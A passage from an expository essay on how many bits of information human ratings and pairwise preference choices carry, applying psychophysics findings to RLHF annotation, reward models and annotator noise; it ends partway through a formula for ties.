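Laming objects to calling the limit a "channel capacity". Engineers measure a channel's capacity in bits per unit of time, while identification experiments measure bits per judgment. A listener who transmits 2 bits per tone and judges one tone every seven seconds transmits about 0.3 bits per second.

This is too strict about terminology, because Shannon also measured information per symbol, but it does undermine the idea that the mind has a fixed bandwidth of 2.5 bits. If a limit on bits per second constrained people's judgments, a longer look should help a great deal, but in Pollack's experiments with lines and shapes it added at most half a bit. In the model from *Efficient numerosity estimation under limited time*, precision grows with viewing time at one rate until it reaches a separate maximum, after which looking longer makes no difference.

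The figure of about 2.5 bits therefore applies when people judge one quality of items presented one at a time in random order, with no reference and limited practice. Smaller steps between items, a reference to look at, or long practice can all raise precision. The limit is thus not a universal constant of the mind, although it is hard to exceed under the usual conditions.

### Order, drift and the middle of the scale

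Raters usually work under similar conditions, scoring one output after another. If each score starts from the last, errors can accumulate. If a rater's reference point on a ten-point scale shifts at random by 0.3 points with each judgment, after 100 judgments it will typically be 3 points from where it started. Laming warns of this in marking exam scripts and in medical screening, where a clinician sees a long series of very similar cases.

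People don't usually wander that far, and Laming's explanation is that they also have an idea of what a typical answer would be. The full model is

Rₙ = θ[Rₙ₋₁ + Bₙ(Sₙ − Sₙ₋₁) + εₙ] + (1 − θ)R_π,

where R_π is the expected answer, which people adjust as they see more items, and θ is a weight between 0 and 1. With θ at 0.7, the rater in the example would stay within about 0.3 points of their usual standard most of the time. The price is a pull toward the middle. In the second week of Laming's experiment, each step up in loudness raised the average answer by only 0.62 to 0.92 steps, depending on the listener. For the most cautious one, the softest and loudest tones were nine steps apart but received average answers less than six apart. An analyst can stretch such scores out again, but that stretches the noise as well.

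Being told the correct answer helped with both problems. In the third week the averages rose to between 0.71 and 0.98 steps per step of loudness. For one listener, the previous tone and answer explained an extra 2% of the variation in answers without feedback and 0.3% with it. The feedback always came last, after 6,000 other judgments, so some of the improvement may be due to practice, although practice does little for judgments of loudness.

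Drift also appears in text labeling. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) had two annotators label a common rhetorical construction in research papers and showed them some items twice without telling them. One annotator gave the same label on 61 of 80 repeats and the other on 67. The second annotator called 5.6% of the items from 2026 annoying in the first batch and 10% in the second, which they labeled on a different day. Their rate was steady within each batch, which looks more like a new standard each day than a gradual change. Because the items came in random order, the shift affected all groups of papers alike, so it distorted comparisons between groups less than the absolute rates.

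Inconsistent annotators can also bias ratings in one direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that removing the most inconsistent annotators from RLHF data moved average ratings by over 13 points out of 100 and changed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. If those annotators had only added random noise, removing them should have left the averages roughly unchanged.

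### Reference examples

If people judge by comparison, a developer can give them a better reference than the previous item. Laming notes that people can distinguish more than five levels when a physical reference lets them divide the range in two, with up to five levels on each side. Going from five levels to ten would add one bit per judgment.

*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested both written reference points and side-by-side display with professional translators. They marked errors in English-to-Japanese translations, which were mostly produced by AI systems, and scored each translation from 0 to 100. In a small trial, the researchers introduced clearer guidelines, a tutorial and a scale in steps of 5 with a description of what each range of scores meant. The average gap between two translators' scores for the same translation fell from 15.9 points to 13.4.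 When the same translator scored a translation twice, the average gap barely changed, from 5.9 points to 5.5. In a larger trial with different translators, showing three translations at once instead of one reduced the gap between translators from 20 points to 17, but again did not make individual translators more consistent.

Both results suggest that references mainly align different people's scales, which helps when a developer pools their scores. This is different from the gain in individual precision that the laboratory work on references gave reason to hope for. The first trial also changed several things at once, so the descriptions of the scores may not have caused the improvement.

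A translation's position on the screen made very little difference to its score, and a stronger neighbour had a very small but consistent effect. Both effects were much weaker than those in the laboratory, perhaps because the translators could see several translations together and go back to change earlier scores. All ten systems in the larger trial received higher average scores when their translations appeared alongside others, so scores from different formats are not equivalent. The gap between the best and worst systems also shrank, from 22 points to 19 with three translations on the screen. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) also found that annotators agreed more about the two best systems when they saw translations side by side, but its results for other pairs of systems were mixed.

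Anything shown to raters can also pull their answers toward it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment with 410 crowdworkers in which a language model suggested labels. The suggestions didn't make the crowdworkers faster, but they did make them feel more confident and moved their labels toward the model's. A suggested label is more intrusive than an example of a 7, because it answers the question for the rater. But the example also reflects someone's opinion of what deserves a 7, and raters who rely on it will reveal more about that opinion and perhaps less about their own.

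### What the records leave out

Researchers commonly shuffle items to deal with order effects. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) gave its human raters the items in random order and left about a week between sessions with different scales. Shuffling keeps order effects from favouring one system, but it doesn't remove them from individual scores. It also means that successive items often differ greatly in quality. Laboratory listeners did better when successive tones were similar, so grouping similar outputs together might make scores more precise. However, this would require a rough idea of the outputs' quality beforehand, and any drift would then affect good and bad outputs differently.

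An analyst who knew the order in which each rater saw the items could estimate how the previous item affected each rating and subtract that effect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out that RLHF datasets usually lack this history. The datasets often include timestamps, but they don't reliably identify the rater and seldom record what the rater had seen before or how long they had been working. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that stressful work may shift what raters prefer. Collecting more labels averages out independent errors, but if most raters shift in the same direction, whatever the cause, the reward model learns the shift.

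Few studies have directly measured how much a rater's score depends on what came before. *FiRE* (2026), a study of methods for ranking translations, tested whether AI judges change their verdict when the order of two translations is swapped. It did not test human annotators this way because they might remember the pair. Scattering hidden repeats through a long session would reduce that problem and measure the effect in each rater.

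## Ratings and free numbers as judgments of value

Showing people the same item more than once also lets an experimenter measure information when a question has no right answer, such as how beautiful a photograph is. If someone gives the same photograph similar scores each time, the scores must reflect a stable opinion of it. The experimenter can then calculate how much a single score reveals about that opinion.

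### Beauty on a scale of ten

In *Beauty isn't special*, Pombo and Pelli (2023) tested whether Miller's limit applies to beauty. They asked 50 people recruited online to rate how much beauty they felt from looking at each image, from 1 (not at all) to 10 (very much). The images came in sets of three, four, six and ten. Each person saw every image in a set five times, in mixed order and never twice in a row. The researchers treated the average of a person's five ratings of an image, rounded to a whole number, as the true value. They calculated how much information each rating transmitted about that average.

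As with tones, the information rose with the number of images and then levelled off at an estimated 2.3 bits. A replication with 50 new people and different images gave 2.1 bits. Both figures fall within Miller's range for single sensory qualities and correspond to four or five levels of beauty.

Each rating is part of the average it is supposed to predict, which could inflate the result. Pombo and Pelli checked this by comparing each rating with the average of the other four, and still found 2.2 bits. Small samples also inflate the estimate, and this check doesn't remove that bias. The largest set produced only 50 ratings per person, and someone choosing among ten levels at random for 50 trials would appear to transmit more than a bit. The excess is much smaller for consistent people, roughly 0.16 bits if each image gets only three different scores. The true plateau may therefore be nearer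 2 bits. The evidence for a plateau comes mainly from the two larger sets, because sets of three or four images can't carry more than 1.6 or 2 bits, respectively, however well people judge them.

The choice of images also helped. Pombo and Pelli used ratings from an earlier study to pick images whose average ratings were spread evenly from 2.7 to 9.8. Competent answers to the same question differ much less, so a rater has smaller differences to judge.

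The experiment measures self-consistency because it uses each person's own average as the true value. Someone who gave every dog a 9 and every landscape a 2 would score very well, even if nobody else agreed. Self-consistency is the right measure for a developer who wants to learn one person's tastes, but not for one who wants to know what people in general think.

Pombo and Pelli also infer that beauty is a single dimension, since people transmit between 3 and 14 bits about stimuli that vary in several qualities. Their experiment could hardly have shown otherwise, because a ten-point scale carries at most 3.3 bits and a person who weighs a dozen qualities still has to give one number.

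### From a correlation to bits

Studies of ratings usually report correlations instead of bits, but there is a simple conversion. Suppose each rating is the true value plus an independent error, and both follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. If the true values have variance v and the errors variance n, the transmitted information is

I = ½ log₂((v + n)/n) = −½ log₂(1 − r²),

where r is the correlation between ratings and true values, and r² = v/(v + n) is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the true values. A correlation of 0.5 gives 0.21 bits, 0.7 gives 0.49 and 0.9 gives 1.20. Reaching 2.3 bits takes a correlation of 0.98.

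Nobody can observe r directly, because the true values are hidden. But two ratings of the same output, with independent errors, have only the true value in common, so they correlate at r². A correlation of 0.5 between two raters therefore means 0.5 bits per rating. Putting 0.5 into the formula as r would give less than half of that. Psychologists call r² the reliability of a rating. If both ratings come from one person, the "true value" is that person's stable opinion. If they come from different people, it is only the part of their opinions that they share, and personal taste counts as noise.

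The formula can greatly overestimate the information when its Gaussian assumption is false. Suppose half the outputs are plainly right, half are plainly wrong, and raters give them 90 and 10 with small random variations. The correlation is close to 1, so the formula gives several bits, but the ratings can't carry more than the 1 bit that separates right from wrong. If the true values are Gaussian, the formula gives a minimum for the information, whatever form the errors take.

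Ordinary judgments of value seem to carry less information than the beauty ratings. *How Many Bits Per Rating* (Kluver, Nguyen and colleagues, 2012) used data from an earlier experiment in which people rated films a second time. On a ten-point scale, one rating carried 0.81 bits about the other. If the person's preference hasn't changed and the errors are independent, the data-processing inequality makes this a lower bound on the information a rating carries about that preference. If the errors are also Gaussian, a rating would carry about 1.2 bits about the preference. *Measuring the intensity of emotions* reports an average correlation of 0.79 between people's first and second ratings of how strongly they felt something, which converts to 1.1 bits. The estimates of 1.2 and 1.1 bits are both roughly half of what Pombo and Pelli found for images picked to be far apart.

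### Numbers with no upper limit

A scale from 1 to 10 might seem to hold people back, and magnitude estimation removes that restriction. The psychologist S. S. Stevens asked people to assign any number they liked in proportion to how strong a stimulus seemed. Lubashevsky (2018), in *Psychophysical laws as reflection of mental space properties*, gives the rule that Stevens proposed for their answers,

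M = kS^β,

where S is the physical intensity, M the number people assign and k a constant. The exponent β is about 1 for the length of a line, 0.5 for brightness and 3.5 for electric shock. A light has to become four times as intense to get double the number, whereas doubling a shock multiplies the number by about 11. In the nineteenth century, Gustav Fechner had proposed a logarithmic rule instead, and researchers still argue over how to reconcile the two.

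That dispute is about the shape of the scale, which doesn't affect the number of bits. If a rater reports the square or the logarithm of what they would otherwise have said, an analyst can convert it back, so the answers carry the same information. Free numbers would carry more only if people judged more precisely when using them.

Laming's experiment with tones suggests that free numbers are no more precise than ratings. He told listeners to call one tone 100 and to number the others in proportion, so that a tone that sounded three times as loud would be 300. Their answers depended on the previous answer in the same way as when they rated the tones from 1 to 10, so he regards the two tasks as psychologically the same. For one listener, the loudness of the tone explained 82% of the variation in the logarithms of the free numbers and 86% of the variation in the ratings, or about 1.2 and 1.4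 bits. The listener gave the free numbers a week earlier, so practice may account for some of the difference.

People also don't use the full range of numbers open to them. Lubashevsky cites an estimate by the psychologist Robert Teghtsoonian that the strongest sensation people can grade seems only about 30 times as great as the weakest. When people judge value with free numbers, each rater also has to invent a unit. One person's 100 may mean the same as another's 10, and there is no physical measurement of an essay that could be used to convert between them.

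### How many grades are worth having

Adding grades to a scale lets a rating carry noticeably more information only while the grades are wide compared with the rater's errors. Rounding a judgment to grades as wide as the standard deviation of those errors loses only about 0.06 bits, while grades twice as wide lose about 0.2 bits.

The older advice fits this calculation. *Searching for the optimal number of response alternatives for the distress scale* summarises a review by Cox, who thought two or three options too few and more than nine of little benefit. The film ratings that Kluver and colleagues analysed gave a lower bound of 0.42 bits per rating with two grades, 0.83 with six and 0.81 with ten. In *Psychometric benefits of self-chosen rating scales over given rating scales*, the reliability of answers to a flourishing questionnaire was 0.64 to 0.67 with four grades and 0.72 to 0.82 with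 eleven.

*How continuous is continuous enough?* (Yang, Sung and Chou, 2026) tested scales from five grades up to a continuous slider on 3,434 Taiwanese school students, who rated how much they would like various activities. Ten questions covered each of six kinds of career interest. For practical, hands-on work, the combined reliability of the ten answers was 0.63 with five grades, 0.73 with seven and 0.77 with nine. It then stayed between 0.76 and 0.80 up to 20 grades. On average across the six interests, the gains slowed at about 7.6 grades, close to Miller's seven.

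But a 101-point scale and the slider had the highest reliability, about 0.84 each. The ten answers together carried 0.71 bits with five grades and 1.33 bits with the slider. Some of this gain may be misleading. Yang and colleagues note that people may be more prone to habits such as choosing extreme answers when a scale has many grades. A steady habit makes a person's ten answers agree with one another, which raises the measured reliability without adding any information about their interests.

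The simulations also suggest that fine scales matter most when there are few answers to combine. Going from three grades to a continuous scale raised reliability from 0.81 to 0.86 in an 11-question test, but only from 0.967 to 0.977 in a 61-question test. Scoring each output once is more like the short test, so a coarse scale could make ratings noticeably less reliable.

For texts, *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* had 12 graduate students score the same 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. The reliability of their average score was 0.957, 0.941 and 0.953 respectively. If the average of k raters has reliability R, a single rater has

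R/(k − (k − 1)R),

which gives 0.65, 0.57 and 0.63, or 0.76, 0.61 and 0.71 bits per rating. The widest range therefore brought no gain. The students could use fractions on all three scales, however, so this compares ranges of numbers more than it compares numbers of grades.

A like or dislike also gives little information when an item's average value is far from the threshold between the two answers, because almost everyone then gives the same answer. Hu, Ahn and Jasin (2026), in *Designing Customer Feedback for Subscription Boxes*, model a rating as an opinion that falls between two thresholds. They use Fisher information, which measures how precisely an answer lets us estimate a value near a given point and is not in bits. Observing the opinion itself would give a Fisher information of 1. By their formula, a like or dislike gives 0.64 when the item's average value is exactly at the threshold,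 but only 0.13 when it is two standard deviations away. In film ratings, a five-point answer gave about 1.7 times as much information as a like or dislike. That ratio couldn't exceed 1.57 if the single threshold were always at the item's average value, so part of the benefit of five grades is that one of their four thresholds is more likely to be near that value.

### What ratings of AI outputs carry

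The same conversion applies to published figures for agreement between raters. *HelpSteer2* (2024) describes a dataset for training reward models, in which about 1,000 annotators scored answers on five-point scales. Agreement on helpfulness was 0.465 at first, which converts to 0.45 bits per rating. The developers collected up to five ratings per answer and kept the three that agreed best, which raised agreement to 0.706. Removing answers whose ratings still differed by more than two points raised it to 0.791. That would be 1.13 bits, but part of the increase is not real, because ratings selected for agreeing will show high agreement even if each is as noisy as the rest. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports 0.89 for a newer dataset, but for graded preferences between two outputs.

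More recent work on single ratings has used smaller groups. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) had people score language models' interpretations of what someone had said. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated how much a model's emotional support soothed the user and helped them see their situation differently, as two separate ratings. The table also includes results for two of the six kinds of item from *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, converted from the 12-person average to a single rater.

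| What people rated | Source | Agreement between raters | Bits per rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to open-ended questions | *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Helpfulness of answers, before filtering | *HelpSteer2* | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Interpretations of what people said | *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* | 0.49–0.55 | 0.49–0.57 |
| Summaries | *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* | 0.53 | 0.54 |
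| Emotional support: new perspective | *What Users Cannot See* | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Emotional support: soothing | *What Users Cannot See* | 0.80 | 1.16 |

The agreement statistics are defined slightly differently, and the conversion is approximate for scales with few grades. The figures for emotional support are also uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval for soothing runs from 0.6 to 1.7 bits. Even so, scores for overall quality seem to carry about half a bit, less than a quarter of what the beauty ratings carried.

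Some of the gap comes from disagreement between people, which the beauty experiment left out. Most of the rest arises because the outputs differ less in value. The beauty ratings had a standard deviation of 3.35 points, so by the Gaussian formula, 2.2 bits implies a typical error of about 0.73 points. If the same person, with the same errors, rated items whose true values had a standard deviation of 1 point, each rating would carry 0.76 bits, or 0.28 bits if the standard deviation were half a point. The ratings would carry less information because the errors would be about as large as the differences between items.

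Good models make this problem worse. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 16 experts scored model outputs from 1 to 5 on several qualities. On one quality, nearly all their scores were close to 5, leaving little variation for ranking the outputs.

Conversely, raters can agree closely when the items vary widely. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had nine people score 300 answers by a very small version of GPT-2, an old language model, from 0 to 100. Pairs of raters correlated at 0.967 on average, which the formula converts to 2.5 bits. If many of the answers were obviously wrong and a few were right, the formula gives too high a figure, for the reason given above. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three people rated how positive or negative 80 sentences were,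 with a reliability of 0.953, or 2.2 bits. Ratings of how coherent the sentences were had a reliability of 0.858, or 1.4 bits. People can evidently get close to the sensory limit when judging text, provided the texts differ plainly in a quality they all understand the same way.

Developers could raise the number of bits per rating by mixing in bad outputs, but a learner that can already recognise nonsense would gain nothing from the extra bits. Each additional rating of the same output also adds less information than the one before. The average of all 12 students' scores for an answer to an open-ended question carries about 1.65 bits, only four times as much as one student's score, while 12 ratings of different answers would carry 4.8 bits in total.

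### Raters who use the scale differently

Part of the disagreement in these figures comes from some raters being more lenient than others. An analyst can correct for this leniency with enough ratings from each person, but many people doubt that the numbers are worth anything when each person gives too few. On this view, a score shows only how each rater ranks the items.

Wang and Shah (2019), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, proved this wrong. They imagine two reviewers who each score one of two papers, assigned at random. Each reviewer can distort the scale in any way that would still give the better paper a higher score. With one paper each, the reviewers provide no ranking, so a method that uses only rankings has to guess and is right half the time.

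Simply choosing the paper with the higher score is no safer. If one reviewer's scores are always higher than the other's, this rule picks whichever paper that reviewer received, and is again right half the time. Wang and Shah show that no fixed rule can beat guessing in every case. But a partly random one can. It picks the paper with the higher score with probability

(1 + w(d))/2,

where d is the difference between the scores and w is any function that increases with d and stays between 0 and 1, such as d/(1 + d).

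*Ranking and Rating Rankings and Ratings* (Wang and Shah, 2020) gives an example in which the first reviewer would score the worse paper 1 and the better one 5, while the second would score them 6 and 8. If the second reviewer gets the better paper, the scores are 1 and 8, and the randomized rule picks the right paper with probability 0.94. If the first reviewer gets it, the worse paper scores 6 and the better one 5, and the probability falls to 0.25. On average the rule is right 59% of the time. It works because each reviewer would score the better paper higher, so if one assignment favors the worse paper, the other favors the better paper by a larger margin. The paper explains that a fixed rule fails completely when the reviewers' scales happen to work against it, while a random one balances good cases against bad.

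The theorem guarantees an advantage, but not a large one. Being right 59% of the time provides less than 0.03 bits, and the gain can be arbitrarily small for some reviewers' scales. A developer would probably recover far more information by estimating each rater's leniency from many ratings, though this can also fail when each person rates only a few items. Wang and Shah quote John Langford, a programme chair of a large machine learning conference in 2012, who tried to correct for reviewers' different scales and "generally found it significantly harmful".

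They also limit their claim to careful work such as peer review. In quick crowdsourced tasks, people's scores may contradict their rankings, and ranking is often easier and faster. Much of the labelling for RLHF falls between the two, since raters may spend minutes on a long answer but have many more to get through.

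## Choosing the better of two outputs

Asking raters to pick the better of two outputs removes the effect of some raters scoring more leniently than others, and picking is often quicker than scoring. Lambert notes that developers usually train on such comparisons and treat ratings as extra data. But each choice carries at most 1 bit, and raters' mistakes reduce that amount.

### Two models of a noisy choice

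In 1927 the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone proposed that people judge an item by a momentary impression, which equals the item's true value plus a random error. Someone comparing two items picks the one that makes the stronger impression. If the errors are independent and Gaussian with standard deviation s, the probability of choosing A over B is

P(A over B) = Φ((v_A − v_B) / (s√2)),

where v_A and v_B are the true values and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below x. When the values differ by s, people pick the better item 76% of the time.

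The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a similar model in 1952, and most reward models rely on it:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Here r_A and r_B are scores. A gap of 1 between them means people choose the better item 73% of the time, a gap of 2 means 88% and a gap of 3 means 95%. Rearranging the equation gives log(P/(1 − P)) = r_A − r_B, so in this model the log odds of the choice, log(P/(1 − P)), equal the gap in score. *When Less Is More* (Xu, Zhang and Wang, 2025) treats the two models as one formula with different curves for turning a gap into a probability.

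Both models measure the gap relative to the noise. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) point out in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* that if the gap and the noise both double, people make the same choices. An even split could therefore mean that two outputs are equally good, or that raters find the difference hard to judge.

### From agreement to bits

Suppose the learner starts out thinking that either output is equally likely to be better, and the rater picks the better one with probability q. Both answers are then equally likely, so H(Y) is 1 bit. The uncertainty that remains once we know which output is better is H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q). The choice therefore carries

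I = 1 − H(q) bits.

A rater who is right 75% of the time transmits 0.19 bits per choice, and one who is right 60% of the time transmits only 0.03. When the probability q of being right is close to 50%, each choice carries about 2.9(q − 0.5)² bits, so halving a rater's advantage over guessing cuts the information to about a quarter.

Nobody can observe q directly, because nobody knows for certain which output is better. But two raters agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. If they are equally good and err independently, they agree with probability a = q² + (1 − q)², which gives

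q = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

Agreement of 73% means each rater is right 84% of the time and transmits 0.36 bits per judgment. At 63% agreement, each is right 75% of the time and transmits 0.20 bits. The "right" answer is the one most raters would choose, so personal taste counts as error.

Most published figures are in or near this range. In the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the labellers who produced the training data agreed with each other 73% of the time, and a separate group who had not taken the screening test agreed 77% of the time. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labellers comparing summaries agreed 72% of the time. For *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), de Langis, Walker and colleagues had three people judge each of 1,000 pairs of chat answers from a dataset by Bai and colleagues. Bai and colleagues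 had reported 63% agreement with their own annotators. The new choices matched the original ones 59% of the time.

In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Agreement was highest for law and regulation and lowest for the arts. *TaP* (2025) reports agreement of almost 80% on a sample of 300 prompts.

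| What raters compared | Source | Agreement | Bits per choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat answers, new choices against original ones | de Langis and colleagues | 59% | 0.13 |
| Research reports | *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* | 71% | 0.34 |
| Summaries | *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | 72% | 0.35 |
| Answers to instructions, training labellers | *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | 73% | 0.36 |
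| Answers to instructions, separate labellers | *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | 77% | 0.44 |
| Answers from two language models | *TaP* | about 80% | 0.49 |

The summaries can be used to test whether labellers' errors are independent. If each labeller is right 83% of the time, as 72% agreement implies, the majority of three should be right 92% of the time. Agreement with the researchers should then rise from 72% for a single labeller to 78% for the majority. It rose to 77%, so the assumption of independence seems reasonable. But the test can't detect a bias that labellers and researchers share, because it counts their shared mistakes as correct answers.

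The calculation also treats all pairs as equally hard. Suppose instead that raters agree 96% of the time on half the pairs and guess on the rest. Average agreement is still 73%. A learner that knows which pairs are easy gets 0.86 bits from each easy pair and nothing from the others, for an average of 0.43 bits, while a learner that can't tell them apart averages 0.17 bits. The figure of 0.36 bits is therefore a minimum if the learner knows how hard each pair is, and a maximum if it doesn't. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 choices for each of 500 pairs, which is enough to estimate each pair's difficulty, but few datasets have that many choices per pair.

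A reward model can match a rater's choices more often than raters match each other's, although people often treat agreement between raters as a ceiling on the model's accuracy. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* calls its 71.4% agreement rate a practical upper bound for models trained on its labels. But if all the pairs were equally hard, a model that always picked the better report would match an individual expert's choice 83% of the time. The limit would be as low as 71% only if every pair were either completely clear or a coin flip.

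Some disagreement between raters comes from personal taste, but people also change their own judgments when asked again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked people to compare two answers to a question they had asked in the past, where one answer drew on personal information about them. Ten participants judged 75 of these pairs again three days later and preferred the same answer in 68% of cases. That corresponds to 0.28 bits per judgment about a person's stable preference, though with so few repeats the true figure could plausibly be between 0.1 and 0.5.

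### Close pairs and hidden differences

When raters split evenly between two outputs, a reward model based on Bradley-Terry learns that they are about equally good. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, offers another explanation. One output may be much worse in a way that raters rarely notice, such as a subtle error in a fluent answer. In Xing's model,

log odds of choosing A = η + βΔ.

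Δ is the difference in value that the rater would find after considering everything relevant. The attention multiplier β measures how much of that difference affects the choice, and η is a default, such as a habit of preferring the longer answer. Bradley-Terry assumes that β is the same for every pair and that η is zero.

The equation comes from rational inattention, an economic theory in which people maximize the benefit of a decision minus a penalty of κ for each unit of information it requires. Their choices then follow an equation of this form, with β = 1/κ. The harder a difference is to detect, the less it influences the choice. The derivation strictly covers only choices given a particular state of the evidence, and Xing adopts the equation for choices in general as a working assumption.

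When attention is low and there is no default, a choice carries approximately

I ≈ β² Var(Δ) / (8 ln 2) bits

about the difference in value, where Var(Δ) is the variance of that difference across the possibilities the learner considers. Information therefore falls with the square of attention. Xing also proves that finding the better of two outputs that differ by δ, with at most a 5% chance of error, takes at least 3.24/(βδ)² independent choices. If βδ is 0.1, raters pick the better output 52.5% of the time and the minimum is 324 choices. At half the attention it is about 1,300. Making a difference twice as noticeable is thus worth as much as collecting four times as many labels.

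Raters miss parts of what they judge. De Langis and colleagues blurred the text so that people had to move the mouse over words to read them. People read the beginnings of answers but skipped more words toward the end, skipping about 22 words in the answers they rejected and 16 in those they chose. Pairs of raters who disagreed had read about the same proportion of the text as pairs who agreed. If everyone skips the last paragraph, an error there won't reduce agreement, so it can't be detected from the figures in the table.

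Uneven attention can also make a reward model learn the wrong ranking from choices that are mostly right. In Xing's example, A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0. The table shows one version of the example, with no defaults.

| Pair | Difference in value | Attention | Log odds | Share choosing the better output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
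| B and C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62.2% |

The majority is right about every pair. But in a Bradley-Terry model, the gap between A and C has to equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. The votes give a gap of 0.1 between A and C, while the other two gaps add up to 0.6, so no set of scores fits. Training finds the closest fit, which is about 0.27 for A, 0.33 for B and zero for C. B ends up above A because its clear win over C raises its score more than its narrow loss to A lowers it. More votes of the same kind won't correct the ranking. It is wrong even when the preferences are much stronger, with 60% choosing A over either rival and 88% choosing B over C.

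Looking at the votes for each pair separately would show that A beats both of the others. In RLHF this is rarely possible, because most prompts have only one pair of outputs, and often only a few people judge it.

Xing also proves that no other method can separate value from attention and defaults using the choice probabilities alone. For any values and attention multipliers assigned to a set of outputs, some set of defaults will reproduce the observed probabilities exactly. Even if we rule out defaults, any values that put the majority's choice first in each pair will fit. In the example, values of 10, 9 and 0 explain the votes as well as 2, 1 and 0. A larger reward model or more votes can't resolve this ambiguity, but outside information might, such as a separate measurement of attention or good reason to think that attention depends only on an answer's length.

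### Votes on chatbots and choices between bars

Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in 57,477 votes on 64 models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Dropping ties and keeping only pairs of models with at least 100 remaining votes left 15,001 votes on 32 models. In these votes, 4.2% of the variation in log odds was cyclic, meaning that no set of scores could reproduce it. In 2,000 simulations, chance produced 2.5% on average, and an excess as large as the real one had a probability of 0.008.

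A single score per model therefore fits the votes very closely, though not perfectly. Using the best scores loses 0.0034 bits per comparison, or about 0.0013 after a rough correction for noise. That is less than a hundredth of what a choice typically carries. Xing acknowledges that pooling different people and prompts could produce the same pattern without any lapse of attention. The result also weakens if ties count as half a win for each model, with the probability becoming 0.06.

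Votes can have a small cyclic share without reflecting considered judgment. If people always favour the more confident answer, this raises confident models' scores without creating cycles.

Xing's other dataset came from an experiment on perception, where the correct answers are known. In 31,854 trials, 25 people chose which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The difference between the bars ranged from zero to three steps. People's sensitivity to this difference varied widely. The log odds rose by 0.45 per step for one person and 2.70 for another.

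Each choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer and only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. The left and right bars were equally likely to be closer, so knowing which one someone picked doesn't help in estimating the size of the difference. Response time carried 0.035 bits about that size, averaging 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was greatest. Together, the choice and its timing provide slightly more than a third of a bit.

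People were also more likely to choose the bar they looked at longer. For the same pair of angles, looking at one bar for a second longer than the other was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it, almost as much as one step of real difference. This doesn't show that looking caused the choice, because people may have looked longer at a bar they were already inclined to pick.

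### Response times

Psychologists explain the link between speed and strength of preference with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold for one option or the other. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses a version with thresholds at +½ and −½ and an average drift equal to the difference in value between the options. The choices then follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and the average decision time is shorter when the difference is larger. If we code the two choices as +1 and −1, the average choice divided by the average decision time is twice the difference in value.

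Response times are most useful when choices are almost unanimous. Under this model, increasing the gap from 4 to 5 raises the share choosing the better output from 98.2% to 99.3%, a change that takes many votes to detect, but it cuts the average response time by 18%. *In-Context Reward Adaptation* proves that a model can't always learn a new rater's preferences from examples that contain only choices, and that adding response times removes this limitation. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) notes that collecting response times requires almost no extra resources and doesn't disturb the person choosing.

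Response times are harder to interpret for text than for rotated bars, because raters spend most of the time reading. De Langis and colleagues found that raters who disagreed took 338 milliseconds per word, only slightly longer than the 315 milliseconds for raters who agreed. Ordinary annotation might show a clearer pattern, because disagreement is an imperfect sign of a close pair and the raters in this study had to move a mouse to reveal words, which slowed them down. Nobody has shown that response times on long answers carry even the 0.035 bits that they carried for the bars.

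Response times may also fail in the case that worries Xing most, when the rater never notices a flaw, because an unnoticed flaw can't speed up the choice. If low attention makes evidence accumulate more slowly, a large hidden difference and a small visible one will produce the same choices and the same times. The experiment with the bars didn't test this, because both bars were in plain view.

### Ties and degrees of preference

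Raters who have to choose between outputs they find equal can only guess, and the learner can't distinguish the guess from a real preference. Letting them declare a tie solves this. In the earlier example, where raters guessed on half the pairs, marking those pairs as ties would raise the information about which output is better from 0.17 bits to 0.43. Raters declared ties in 31% of comparisons in the Chatbot Arena data and 18% in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*.

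Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, describe an extension of Bradley-Terry for ties that Rao and Kupper published in 1967. The probability of choosing A becomes

P(A over B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + λe^(r_B)),

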